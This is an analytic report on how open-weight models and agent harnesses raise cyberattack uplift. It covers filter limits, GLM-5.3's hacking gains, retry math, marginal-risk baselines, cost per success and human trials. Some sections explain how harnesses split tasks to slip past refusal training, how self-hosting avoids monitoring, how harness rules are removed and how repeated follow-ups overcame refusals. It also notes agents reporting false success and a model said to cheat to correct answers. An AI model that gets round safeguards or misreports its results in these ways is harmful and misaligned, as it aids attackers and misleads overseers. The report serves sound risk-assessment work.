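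### Why biology may be a poor guide to hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. They contrast this with tendencies such as rudeness, which require no particular knowledge. The details of how a biological virus spreads fit the first description well. Hacking fits neither description, because it includes some specialised facts but much of it is the ability to read a program closely, notice what its author overlooked and keep trying until something works.

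Repairing a software flaw takes much the same understanding as exploiting it. A training-data filter that removed every explanation of memory flaws would also remove bug reports, security advice and much of the discussion of how memory works. In *GLM-5*, Z.ai presents its model as a tool for "agentic engineering", so a filter this broad would damage the programming ability the company is trying to sell. A narrower filter, aimed at finished exploits and attack manuals, would preserve that ability but also leave most of the understanding needed for hacking. Casper and colleagues list how to separate offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question.

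The TAR results are only limited evidence to the contrary. Blocking cybersecurity knowledge reduced the model's general knowledge less than blocking biology did, but the general knowledge test didn't measure programming ability. The WMDP questions are four-option multiple choice and don't test whether a model can break into a computer. Qi and colleagues found the large drop in programming ability in a model whose blocked subject was biology, and they didn't examine the cybersecurity version.

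Supplying missing facts also seems easier in computer security. Companies publish descriptions of flaws and their fixes, and a model that can search the web can read both. In *GLM-5.3*, noze reports results on CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model must trigger a known flaw in real software. With the same model and software, the success rate rose from 3.45% when the model received the least information about the flaw to 17.12% when it received the most. Withholding facts from the weights therefore achieves less when the user can put them in the prompt. The model already knew how to program, though, so the result doesn't show that documents can replace skill.

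O'Brien and colleagues partly answer the open-book problem by arguing that if dangerous information is easy to find, a person could look it up without the model's help. This argument is more convincing when the person needs only facts than when they also need work done. Someone who finds a published description of a flaw may still be unable to write the exploit, and the model could do that for them.

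The expense of producing training data, which O'Brien's team hoped would hold attackers back, is also probably smaller in hacking than in biology. In biology, an expert may have to write or check the training examples, but in hacking a computer can often check the result by testing whether the program crashes. Developers can therefore train a model by letting it practise and rewarding success, without experts writing out every answer, though building good practice tasks still takes skill and computation.

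### What GLM-5.3 adds

GLM-5.3 makes these concerns more concrete, because Z.ai says it kept GLM-5.2's base model and changed only the post-training. In Z.ai's own tests, reported in *GLM-5.3*, the new model solved 105 of ExploitGym's 869 exploitation tasks within two hours, up from 29 for GLM-5.2. Its score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, also rose, from 46.2 to 66.9. The two scores may have risen together because the skills overlap, or because Z.ai trained the model on both.

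Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent", which researchers often use to mean that a skill appeared without deliberate training. The word is misleading if it suggests that Z.ai wasn't training for security at all. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Both accounts could be accurate, since Z.ai could have trained the model on security tasks and still found that the ability outpaced its expectations. The largest gains were in exploitation, so some of the skill may have carried over from training on finding flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the model's specific training data as undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the ability was trained deliberately.

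If a model's hacking skill came from deliberate practice on security tasks, its developer could leave those tasks out of training. Moonshot says it partly did this by cutting hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the skill came largely from general training in programming, leaving out security tasks would achieve much less, and to reduce the skill further the developer would have to limit the coding ability that customers want.

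On either account, people who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June already had the base model from which Z.ai produced a model better at hacking in August. They lacked Z.ai's post-training. The company hasn't published what that cost, so outsiders can't tell how large a barrier it was, but it surely cost much more than removing refusals.

GLM-5.3 shows that testing the hacking knowledge of a base model, or of the first product made from it, can greatly understate what further training will bring out. It doesn't show that pretraining filters fail, because Z.ai hasn't said that it filtered security material from the base model, and a base without that material might have gained much less from the same post-training. Settling the question would require filtering a large model, giving it the same kind of post-training and comparing it with an unfiltered one.

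### What a partial barrier is worth

The best reply to these objections is that a safeguard can be useful without stopping everyone. Many would-be attackers have little money or patience and may give up, and delaying the others gives defenders time to fix their software. Qi and colleagues criticise such defences but accept that they may raise costs for some adversaries. Rathi and Radford argue similarly that after filtering, a developer could restore the missing material fairly efficiently through further training, but an adversary would find this quite expensive.

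When Hossain and colleagues weakened their attack to at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data, one tuned defence cut a model's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. With the same defence, another model still scored 0.41. Defences of this kind may help against careless or accidental tampering, such as when a company fine-tunes a model on its own documents and unintentionally weakens the model's refusals.

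The reply is weaker against deliberate attackers because people can share modified copies, as they did with GLM-5.3, so the barrier has to deter the most capable person willing to upload one. Attackers may also need less skill than before. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when attackers have a model to help with the engineering, tamper resistance largely depends on how much the work costs.

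A safeguard that can be removed would still be useful if removing it cost $1 million, because that would rule out most criminal groups and might delay a public copy without the safeguard by months. Filtering and suppressing biological knowledge during pretraining could plausibly raise the cost of removal, though published attacks still cost far less than $1 million. For hacking, the case for even a modest delay rests mostly on analogy, and a developer who relies on such a delay should first pay a skilled outside team to try to restore the model's hacking ability.

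## How an agent harness makes a language model act on its own

Removing a model's refusals changes only the text it returns. A chat model can write a command that lists the files on a computer, but a person has to run the command, paste the result into the conversation and ask what to do next. An agent harness is software that does these steps in the person's place. The model and the harness together make an agent, which can work for hours without human input.

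*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, defines a harness as three procedures, h = (C, U, T). C selects the text that the model receives, U carries out the model's response and updates the record of the task, and T determines when to stop. Starting from the initial state of the task, s, the harness repeats

text = C(s), response = model(text), new s = U(s, response)

until T(s) signals the end. The model does only the middle step, and most of the rest is ordinary software. Nothing in the definition is specific to hacking. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which programmers use to write and repair software, have the same structure.

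### What each part adds

Suppose a programmer asks a chat model to fix a payroll program that pays the wrong amount in leap years. The model replies once with a suggested change and stops. In an *action loop*, the harness adds the result of each action to the model's input and calls the model again. One of the harnesses used by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, does little more than this.

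A loop is of little use if the model can only produce text, so the harness also supplies *tools*. It gives the model a short description of each tool, and the model calls one by writing its name and inputs in an agreed format. Ordinary software then runs the tool. For the payroll program, the model needs to open and edit files and run the program. A command line is enough for all of this, because it can start almost any other program on the computer.

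Giving an agent more tools doesn't reliably help it. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 systems for automated penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. One of the 13 scored about the same with a reduced set of tools as with its full set.

The harness provides *memory* because a model retains nothing from one call to the next. The model can use only what it learned in training and what the harness puts in its text, which has a maximum length. A simple harness appends every result, so after a few hours the important facts are buried under old output. A better one summarises earlier work, saves notes to a file and retrieves them when they become relevant. Peng and colleagues found that memory management was a key factor in the systems' performance. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of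 the source code of eleven coding agents, cites an experiment on a software repair benchmark in which long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points and tools added 3.3. Changing only the model's standing instructions lowered the score by 2.3 points.

Even with a good memory, an agent that only picks its next action can spend hours on a side issue. Harnesses therefore add *planning*, often by having the model write a to-do list and update it as it works. Plans can also do harm. In one METR test, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, reached the fourth step before recognising that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

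A harness can check whether a model's answer works, which a chat model can't do on its own. For example, it can run a payroll program on leap-year data and return the wrong totals to the model. In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much such feedback helps. They gave agents the source code of real programs and asked for an input that would make the program follow a particular execution path. This skill matters for finding flaws in rarely used code. Seven Chinese models running in Claude Code succeeded on average 19.3% of the time without feedback. When the agents could use a program to check how close their input had come, the average rose to 36.4%, and every model improved.

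That checking program was always right. Often no such program exists, and the harness has to ask a model whether a step worked. Eight of the 13 systems that Peng and colleagues tested reported a false flag at least once, and switching to stronger closed models did not eliminate the problem. In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) had a separate model grade the explanations that an agent's checker gave for its verdicts. The explanations scored 0.92 out of 1 for caution when the verdict was failure and 0.70 when it was success. No human labels confirmed these grades, but like the false flags, they suggest that agents tend to declare success too readily.

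The last part is *parallel copies*. A harness can run the same model many times at once, with different instructions for each copy. Claude Code can start helpers to search a large program while the main loop continues. Another METR harness has several copies propose the next action and others rate the proposals, then carries out the highest-rated one. But Peng and colleagues found that on easy and medium tasks, systems with a single agent often did as well as those with several.

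### Why retrying changes the odds

Checking matters most when each step of a job depends on the one before, as in a network intrusion. One of AISI's cyber ranges is a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack. Suppose an agent completes each step with probability 0.9. The chance that it completes all 32 is

0.9³² ≈ 0.034,

or about 3%. Now suppose that it may try each step up to three times. A step fails only if all three tries fail, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so the chance of completing the chain is

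(1 − 0.001)³² ≈ 0.97.

The retries add little work because most steps succeed on the first try. An agent that completes the chain needs about 36 tries on average instead of 32. A far more reliable model with only one try at each step would complete the chain less often than an agent that can retry. At 99% success per step, it would do so about 72% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, that the agent detects every failure and that a failed try carries no penalty. Relaxing any one of these assumptions changes the result substantially.

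| Assumptions | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| One try per step | 3% |
| Three tries; independent, failures detected and free | 97% |
| Half of first-try failures come from a mistake that every retry repeats | 19% |
| The agent detects only 80% of its failures | 49% |
| Each failed try has a 50% chance of alerting a defender, who ends the attack | 18% |

The bottom two rows come from the same formula. If c is the chance that the agent can still retry after a failure, a step succeeds with probability 0.9 × (1 + 0.1c + (0.1c)²). This is about 0.978 when c = 0.8 and about 0.947 when c = 0.5. The difference between these values and 0.999 is small for a single step but compounds over 32 steps.

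Independence is probably the least realistic assumption. An agent that is wrong about which machine holds a file can rewrite its command three times and fail each time for the same reason. Lohrasbi and colleagues count a change of syntax, tool or machine name as repetition if the agent keeps the assumption that failed. They define recovery as requiring something like a new hypothesis or a search for evidence that would settle the question.

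A defender who responds to alerts can violate all three assumptions. Disconnecting a machine or changing a password makes later attempts fail together, and may also undo steps the agent has completed and no longer checks. Successful steps can also trigger alerts. If each one carried a 2% chance of detection, a defender would stop nearly half of otherwise successful attacks. AISI notes that its ranges lack active defenders and penalties for triggering alerts, so agents there can retry almost freely. Success on such a range is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would perform against defenders who respond to alerts.

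### An early test of a specialised layer

In the best-known demonstration of what a harness can add to a network attack, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), a team from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines and had the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, attack them in two ways. In the first, the model wrote commands for an ordinary command line, with instructions that an expert had helped to write. In the second, the model gave broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, to an intermediate layer of software, which used conventional programs to translate each task into detailed commands. The layer also kept a database of what the agent had found, which the model could search.

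The agent succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks with the layer and on 3 without it. Success meant obtaining at least one important file or machine in at least one of five attempts, which is a fairly low bar. When success required all five attempts to work, the agent succeeded on 28 networks with the layer and none without it. The successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 each in model fees.

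The comparison pitted a specialised harness against a plain one, since the command-line version also had a loop and a tool. In logs of the plain version run with several models, between 47% and 90% of the tasks it attempted were irrelevant to the goal, and it carried out many of the relevant ones incorrectly. Its memory was also poor. In one run, the agent issued 108 commands and accumulated 54,000 tokens of text, including more than 30,000 characters of file paths from a single command.

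Singer and colleagues then ran tests on ten of the networks with parts of the layer removed. Without the broad tasks, none of ten models succeeded on any network, even with the database and a fixed menu of smaller actions. Without direct access to the database and a related service that suggested routes through the network, models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. Changing the model made less difference. With the full layer, all ten models, including small and cheap ones, succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks.

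These results are stronger evidence about the layer than about the models. Experts wrote the layer's programs, which did the work that requires the most security knowledge. When the researchers had Claude Sonnet 3.5 carry out the tasks as well as plan them, it succeeded on none of three networks. In its account of an earlier version of the work, Anthropic acknowledges that the team built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind. The networks had no defenders, and the attacks used only known vulnerabilities.

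Newer models need the layer less. In January 2026 the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted Anthropic's announcement that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of networks with only standard tools (Schneier (2026), *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*). One of these networks simulated the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax. Anthropic reports that the model completed this simulation in two of five trials, but that it made no meaningful progress on five of nine networks without the specialised toolkit.

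In their 2025 study, Singer and colleagues found that DeepSeek and Llama 3 models didn't follow instructions or run commands correctly when used with existing attack systems. In later tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed several multistage attack scenarios, writing and repairing its own scripts (Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The tests differ too much to measure progress, but the best open-weight models no longer fail in these basic ways. *A Reference Harness for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2026) raises the possibility that models will take over more of what harnesses now do, which would make much of the work on elaborate harnesses useful only temporarily.

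### How much of the credit belongs to the model

In a more recent comparison, Shi and colleagues ran several 2026 models in both Claude Code and Terminus 2, a general-purpose harness. With feedback available, GLM-5.2 solved 41.7% of the tasks in Claude Code and 10.0% in Terminus 2, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro solved 35.0% and 20.7%. The gap for GLM-5.2 is as large as the gap between the best and worst of the seven models when all ran in Claude Code.

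There is no single answer to what share of GLM-5.2's score comes from its harness. The scores of GLM-5.2 and its predecessor, GLM-5.1, show why.

| Model | Terminus 2 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 1.7% | 23.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.0% | 41.7% |

Going from the older model in Terminus 2 to the newer model in Claude Code adds 40 points. Upgrading the model first adds 8.3 points and then changing the harness adds 31.7, so the model seems to account for about a fifth of the gain. If the harness changes first, it adds 21.6 points and the model adds 18.4, which is almost half. The newer model gained more from the harness change than the older one did, so part of the gain comes from combining the two.

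These figures need some caution because each combination had only one attempt at each of 60 tasks, and some attempts produced no valid score. Sending execution down a chosen path is also well short of building an exploit. The number of tool calls alone doesn't explain the gap. Another model, Kimi K2.6, typically made about 240 tool calls per task in Terminus 2 and solved 3.7% of the tasks, while in its own maker's harness it typically made 68 and solved 16.7%. It solved 35.0% in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models.

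On METR's suite of long tasks, by contrast, neither Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 did significantly better than METR's own simpler harnesses. The two findings may be compatible, because a poorly suited harness can hide most of a model's ability, as Terminus 2 seems to have done, while refining a harness that already works may add little. Peng and colleagues' comparison fits this explanation, since two ordinary coding agents with minimal instructions outscored most of the 13 specialised systems running on the same open-weight DeepSeek model. An attacker may therefore not need purpose-built software, although most of the systems still failed hard tasks that required combining several vulnerabilities.

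Researchers disagree about whether the harness will matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on a software repair benchmark, depending on the harness. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, though that range combines two models. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* ("scaffold" means harness), tested the idea directly on general research and reasoning tasks. Changing the harness shifted one model's accuracy by as much as 28 points, and on the harder tasks the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured harness.

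*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) shows that differences between models disappear from the scores when the harness makes all the critical decisions. This probably explains part of Singer and colleagues' finding that ten quite different models performed similarly with the full layer. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) also points out that if an evaluator runs a harness on only one benchmark, the effect of the harness can't be separated from that of the benchmark.

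Commercial interests make it harder to judge how much a harness contributes. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, argues that "the moat is the system, not the model", because small open-weight models recovered much of the analysis behind flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase its Mythos model. Fort writes for Aisle, a startup that builds such systems, while Anthropic sells the models. Aspen Digital reports a similar demonstration by Niels Provos, who used a harness with less capable Claude models to replicate findings from models like Mythos. These demonstrations show that a harness can close part of the gap between weaker and stronger models on chosen cases, but not how the models would compare if the stronger one had an equally good harness.

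Someone judging an open-weight release often needs to know why an agent got stuck. AISI found that GLM-5.2 progressed well into its 32-step range before stalling, but says it can't tell from this whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Better memory or planning software might overcome a planning problem, whereas a missing skill calls for a better model, further training or specialised tools. AISI also says its results probably understate the capability of open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to optimise their performance.

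One way to separate the causes is to give the model only the difficult step, with everything it needs to know. Singer and colleagues did something close to this with Claude Sonnet 3.5. The model failed on all three test networks when it had to do everything. When it did only one kind of task and conventional programs did the rest, it could succeed on all three, depending on the kind of task. This suggests that it had several of the necessary skills but could not combine them reliably. Retries and better tools help most in that situation.

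### What a harness does to safeguards

Models are trained to refuse requests based on the text they receive, and the harness selects that text. An attacker can deliberately split a job into harmless-looking requests, but a harness divides long jobs into steps even when nobody is trying to disguise them. The steps' shared purpose may appear only in the overall plan, which may be in the context of a different copy of the model. In recent evaluations, models seldom refused agentic hacking tasks anyway.

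Some steps may not involve a model. In Singer and colleagues' design, conventional programs ran the exploits, so refusal training could affect only the planner, a model that worked with broad tasks.

The provider of a closed service can still connect the steps of an attack by monitoring use, but a self-hosted model has no such monitoring. Singer and colleagues couldn't evaluate some of OpenAI's models because safeguards on the public API stopped the models from carrying out attacks. In Lohrasbi and colleagues' study, a provider's filter even blocked a request to grade the log of a finished attack.

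A harness can have its own safeguards, such as asking a person to approve risky commands, limiting which machines the agent may reach and keeping a log that the agent can't alter. *A Reference Harness for Autonomous Penetration Testing* calls the harness the natural place for such limits, because every action passes through it. These safeguards work well for a company that wants to keep its own agent from causing damage, but they don't restrain an attacker, who can change the rules or use a different harness. In *CyberPersistBench* (2026), rules built into two companies' coding agents blocked some of the 203 hacking tasks, while runs in a neutral research harness covered all of them.

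People can also make a model more capable after its release by giving it a better harness. On Shi and colleagues' tasks, GLM-5.2 succeeded only about a quarter as often in Terminus 2 as it did in Claude Code with the same weights, so a developer who had tested it only in Terminus 2 would have underestimated what it could do.

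## What uplift means and what it is compared with

Testing GLM-5.2 in a good harness measures the model's capability. How much better off an attacker is for having the model also depends on what that attacker could do before. Uplift is the difference. For a given attacker and target,

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it),

where P is a probability. The outcome can also be a quantity, such as hours of work or machines breached, as long as the attacker, the target and the time allowed stay the same.

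Suppose an extortionist wants to break into a dental practice's network. The chance of success is 5% with a search engine and free hacking tools, 20% with the open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and 22% with a newly released one. The new model's uplift is 17 percentage points compared with having no AI, but only 2 points compared with the models already available. Marginal risk depends on the 2-point uplift, the number of attackers, and how much damage they do. If 1,000 such extortionists each try once a year, the release adds about 20 break-ins a year, or more if it leads new people to try.

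A model's capability can differ greatly from the uplift it gives its users. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which an AI agent, run once on its own, did not get past the outer zone of a test network. Among professional testers, 15% of those without AI got further, compared with 65% of those who directed the same agent. Testing only the agent would have missed this uplift of 50 percentage points. Conversely, a model that can break into a network unaided gives close to zero uplift to a state hacking agency that could already do so reliably.

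An agent's capability matters more directly to uplift when an attacker can leave the agent to work alone. If the agent succeeds with probability a and the attacker without it succeeds with probability b, the uplift is at least a − b. For an unskilled attacker, b is near zero, so almost all of the agent's probability of success counts as uplift.

### Six steps for judging marginal risk

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from computer security for working out what open-weight models add to existing risk. They illustrated its six steps with the automated discovery of software flaws.

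1. *Identify the threat.* The analyst names the misuse, the likely attackers and their resources. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, since finding flaws and writing malicious software need separate analyses.
2. *Describe the existing risk without open models.* Attackers have long used fuzzers, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks.
3. *Describe the existing defences.* Defenders run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders who report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
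4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* The analyst works out what open models add, given the existing risk and defences. If the comparison is with a closed model, this includes checking how well that model's safeguards work.
5. *Assess how easily defenders can respond.* They may be able to build new defences, including with the same models.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.*

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated flaw-finding to be low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated flaw-finding with open models. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically as models improved. Models have improved enormously since then, so this judgment is now mainly of historical interest, but the steps are still useful. An analyst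 repeating the second step today would have to count every downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 as part of the existing risk.

Few evaluators complete all the steps. Kapoor and colleagues found gaps in six of the seven misuse studies they examined. More than two years later, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

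### How small increments add up

Suppose developers agree to release any model that adds no more than 2 percentage points to the extortionist's chance of success. Ten releases could raise that chance from 5% to 25%, even though every model met this limit. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" scenario. It arises when each model's baseline includes the models released before it.

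*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts such a "post-AI" baseline with a "pre-AI" one, which might include only the technology of 2023. It finds that AI developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. The choice matters especially for open-weight models, because they stay in the post-AI baseline permanently once released, while closed models can drop out of it.

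Competition creates a related problem. If two companies are about to publish equally capable models, either of which alone would raise the extortionist's chances by 10 points, the second release adds almost nothing, so each company can excuse its own release by pointing to the other's. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of AI companies' policies, warns that one company's defection could lead many others to lower their protections at the same time.

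The argument for a post-AI baseline is that an attacker who already has an equally good model gains little from another. Blocking the second release would therefore prevent few attacks and lose the model's benefits. This is a good argument about one release, but it gives no reason to stop measuring total uplift. AI companies don't yet use a common baseline, but they could report uplift against both and set a ceiling on the larger figure. Nuclear regulators use a similar ceiling. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the British industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, however risky other plants may be.

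A developer can also choose a baseline that the attacker can't use. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter measures for those well below them. But the best closed models have system-level safeguards, so an open-weight model well behind them may still be the best one a criminal can use privately, and its uplift for that person could be large.

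### Skill, speed, scale and freedom from oversight

A model can help attackers by giving novices skills they lack, saving experts time, running many attacks at once and letting people work unobserved. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, expects less-skilled people to manage attacks that were beyond them, criminal groups to work faster and on a larger scale, and states to supplement their human operators. A state agency that already has better hacking tools than any public model can provide seems to have the least to gain, so it is a useful hard case for judging uplift.

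The agency gains almost no *skill*, because its staff already know how to do the work. Even novices gain less than it seems if they could have bought a phishing kit or rented ransomware from criminals. In that case, the right comparison is with a novice who has those products. Skill uplift is largest for attacks that nobody sells in a convenient form.

*Speed* helps experts more when the task a model speeds up takes a larger share of the operation's time. If writing code takes 20% of that time and a model halves it, the operation becomes 10% shorter. An agency that spends months waiting for an official to open a malicious document would gain little. A criminal who wants to exploit a newly patched flaw before companies install the patch could benefit much more, because a few days might determine whether the attack works.

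The agency's existing tools may not give it enough *scale*, because even good tools need operators, and fifty operators can pursue only so many targets. Parallel copies of a model could let the agency attack hundreds of lightly defended organisations that weren't worth an expert's time. They would help much less against one closely watched ministry, where every extra attempt risks setting off an alarm.

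*Freedom from oversight* can also be valuable to a well-equipped agency, which may have excellent exploits but no strong language model of its own. Using an American company's service would reveal the agency's targets to that company. A self-hosted open-weight model avoids this, even if it is somewhat weaker. The benefit disappears if the agency has already trained or stolen a comparable model.

An ordinary criminal gains more from freedom from oversight when closed services are good at stopping misuse. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research institute RAND that gives a rough idea of how much refusals get in the way. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those, or one in five of everyone with AI, had to follow up three or more times. This suggests that refusals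 were more of a nuisance than a barrier. But participants in an authorised study had no reason to fear that a provider would report them, so the trial can't show how much that fear deters criminals.

Whether an attacker already has better tools is therefore relevant mainly to the question about skill. An analyst would still need to ask whether the attacker is short of staff, time or privacy.

### What $10,000 buys

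Scale depends on price. AISI reported the cost of model runs on its 32-step simulated corporate network, each limited to 100 million tokens. The table applies those prices to a $10,000 budget.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per run | $85 | $46 | $1.19 |
| Runs for $10,000 | about 118 | about 217 | about 8,400 |
| Success rate at which a success costs $170 | 50% | 27% | 0.7% |

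These are the developers' advertised prices, and the figure for GLM-5.2 is an estimate. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed. An attacker who self-hosts pays for a server instead, and the cost per run depends on how busy that server is.

The number of runs matters less than what a success costs. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p runs on average, so

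cost per success = price per run ÷ p.

A closed model that costs $85 per run and succeeds half the time costs $170 per success. V4-Pro would cost the same per success if only about one run in 140 succeeded.

However, some cheap runs never succeed. On AISI's network, GLM-5.2 typically stalled after step 11, and V4-Pro did less well than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for hacking even when it was new. If every run stops because the model lacks the same skill, p is zero, and all 8,400 runs the attacker could buy would fail. If the passwords stolen by step 11 are valuable in themselves, stealing them is a separate goal with its own success rate and cost.

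Evaluators may find it hard to tell a zero success rate from a small one. AISI gave each model ten runs, and a model that completes the attack 10% of the time would fail all ten in about 35% of such tests. If V4-Pro's true rate were 0.1%, ten runs would almost certainly produce no successes, but 8,400 runs would produce about eight, at a cost of roughly $1,190 per success. The 0.1% rate is hypothetical, and nothing in AISI's results suggests that the true rate is that high. Still, the cheaper a model is to run, the less reassuring a few failures should be, unless the evaluator also knows why the runs stalled.

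For its shorter tasks, AISI also reported costs on those that both models in a pair solved every time. These costs can be compared directly because the cost per task is also the cost per success. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro, about one forty-fifth as much. These figures show a saving on work that the open-weight models can do reliably, but they don't show one on harder work.

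Model fees also leave out the attacker's own time. A person who spent five minutes checking each of 8,400 runs would need 700 hours. If each check is valued at $20, a V4-Pro run costs $21.19 and an Opus run $105, so Opus costs about 5 times as much instead of about 71 times. Software can do some of this checking but not all of it. In Yu and colleagues' trial, experts rejected 25.5% of the findings that AI-assisted testers reported.

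The difference between $85 and $1.19 hardly matters for a single valuable target. A gang hoping for a million-dollar ransom would have good reason to pay for the better model if it could use that model without interference. Low prices matter more when there are many targets, each worth little.

### What trials with people have found

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give AI to some people but not others and compare their results. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such trials in various fields. One who was working on a cybersecurity study said it was hard to make the test environments realistic enough for the results to matter. Researchers also can't recruit real criminals, so they rely on students and professionals, whose motives and constraints are different.

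For the RAND trial, which AISI commissioned, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 novices and technically trained people three complete attack chains between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants had AI. Yu and colleagues recruited 40 penetration testers, paired them by experience and randomly chose one of each pair to receive a coding agent. Everyone then had eight hours to attack a four-zone network with only one zone reachable from outside. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program functions. Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) gave 62 employees, half of them experts in offensive security, an hour on one hacking challenge without AI and an hour on another with it.

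| Trial | Model | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Llama 3 405B, open-weight | Novices completed 22% more phases of an attack with AI and experts 6% fewer; neither difference was statistically significant |
| Basque and colleagues | GPT-4o by default, closed | Novices understood programs twice as fast; experts barely improved |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, closed | On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants; uplift was mostly not significant |
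| Yu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, through an API | 65% reached the internal network with AI, 15% without; average scores were 65.95 and 26.75 |

The results for reverse engineering come from *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (Basque, 2025), a study with 24 experts and 24 novices. All the models they could use were closed.

RAND's lack of statistical significance is weak evidence that AI didn't help. If about 40 people in a skill group had AI and 40 didn't, and roughly half succeeded, the difference would need to be about 22 percentage points to be significant. An 18-point effect could easily be real and still fall short. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but this difference wasn't significant either. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without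 AI.

AI helped RAND's novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave the novices some combination of basic skills and motivation to carry on. If that also happens outside the laboratory, AI could increase the number of people who attempt attacks. A trial with a fixed number of participants can't measure that increase.

RAND's result was out of date less than a month after the trial's publication. In June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only to deal with programs that had hung. RAND's participants had used chatbots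 from 2025 for up to eight hours. The new test wasn't an uplift trial, since nobody recruited novices to operate the agent. But if novices can install Claude Code and type a simple request, their uplift on these challenges is probably close to 100% minus their old success rate.

Yu and colleagues' trial is the best evidence on what current agents add for people who already know the work. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI scored higher. AI raised the share of people who reached the internal network by 50 percentage points. That estimate is imprecise, with a rough 95% interval of 24 to 76 points (ignoring the pairing), but the uplift is clearly large. Model fees were about $7.50 per participant, or about 5% of each participant's payment. At an uplift of 50 points, that is about $15 in fees for each additional person who got inside.

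Skill still made a difference. The highest score, 158, went to someone without AI, while the best AI-assisted score was 135. Participants also redirected the agent when it got stuck. One told it to leave an application and try another, which led into the internal network. The agent working alone kept trying the first application and never got in. Of the 13 AI-assisted testers who reached the internal network, 12 entered through the same application. An attacker with a thousand copies of one model may therefore get far fewer than a thousand independent attempts, and a defender might block most of them by fixing one flaw.

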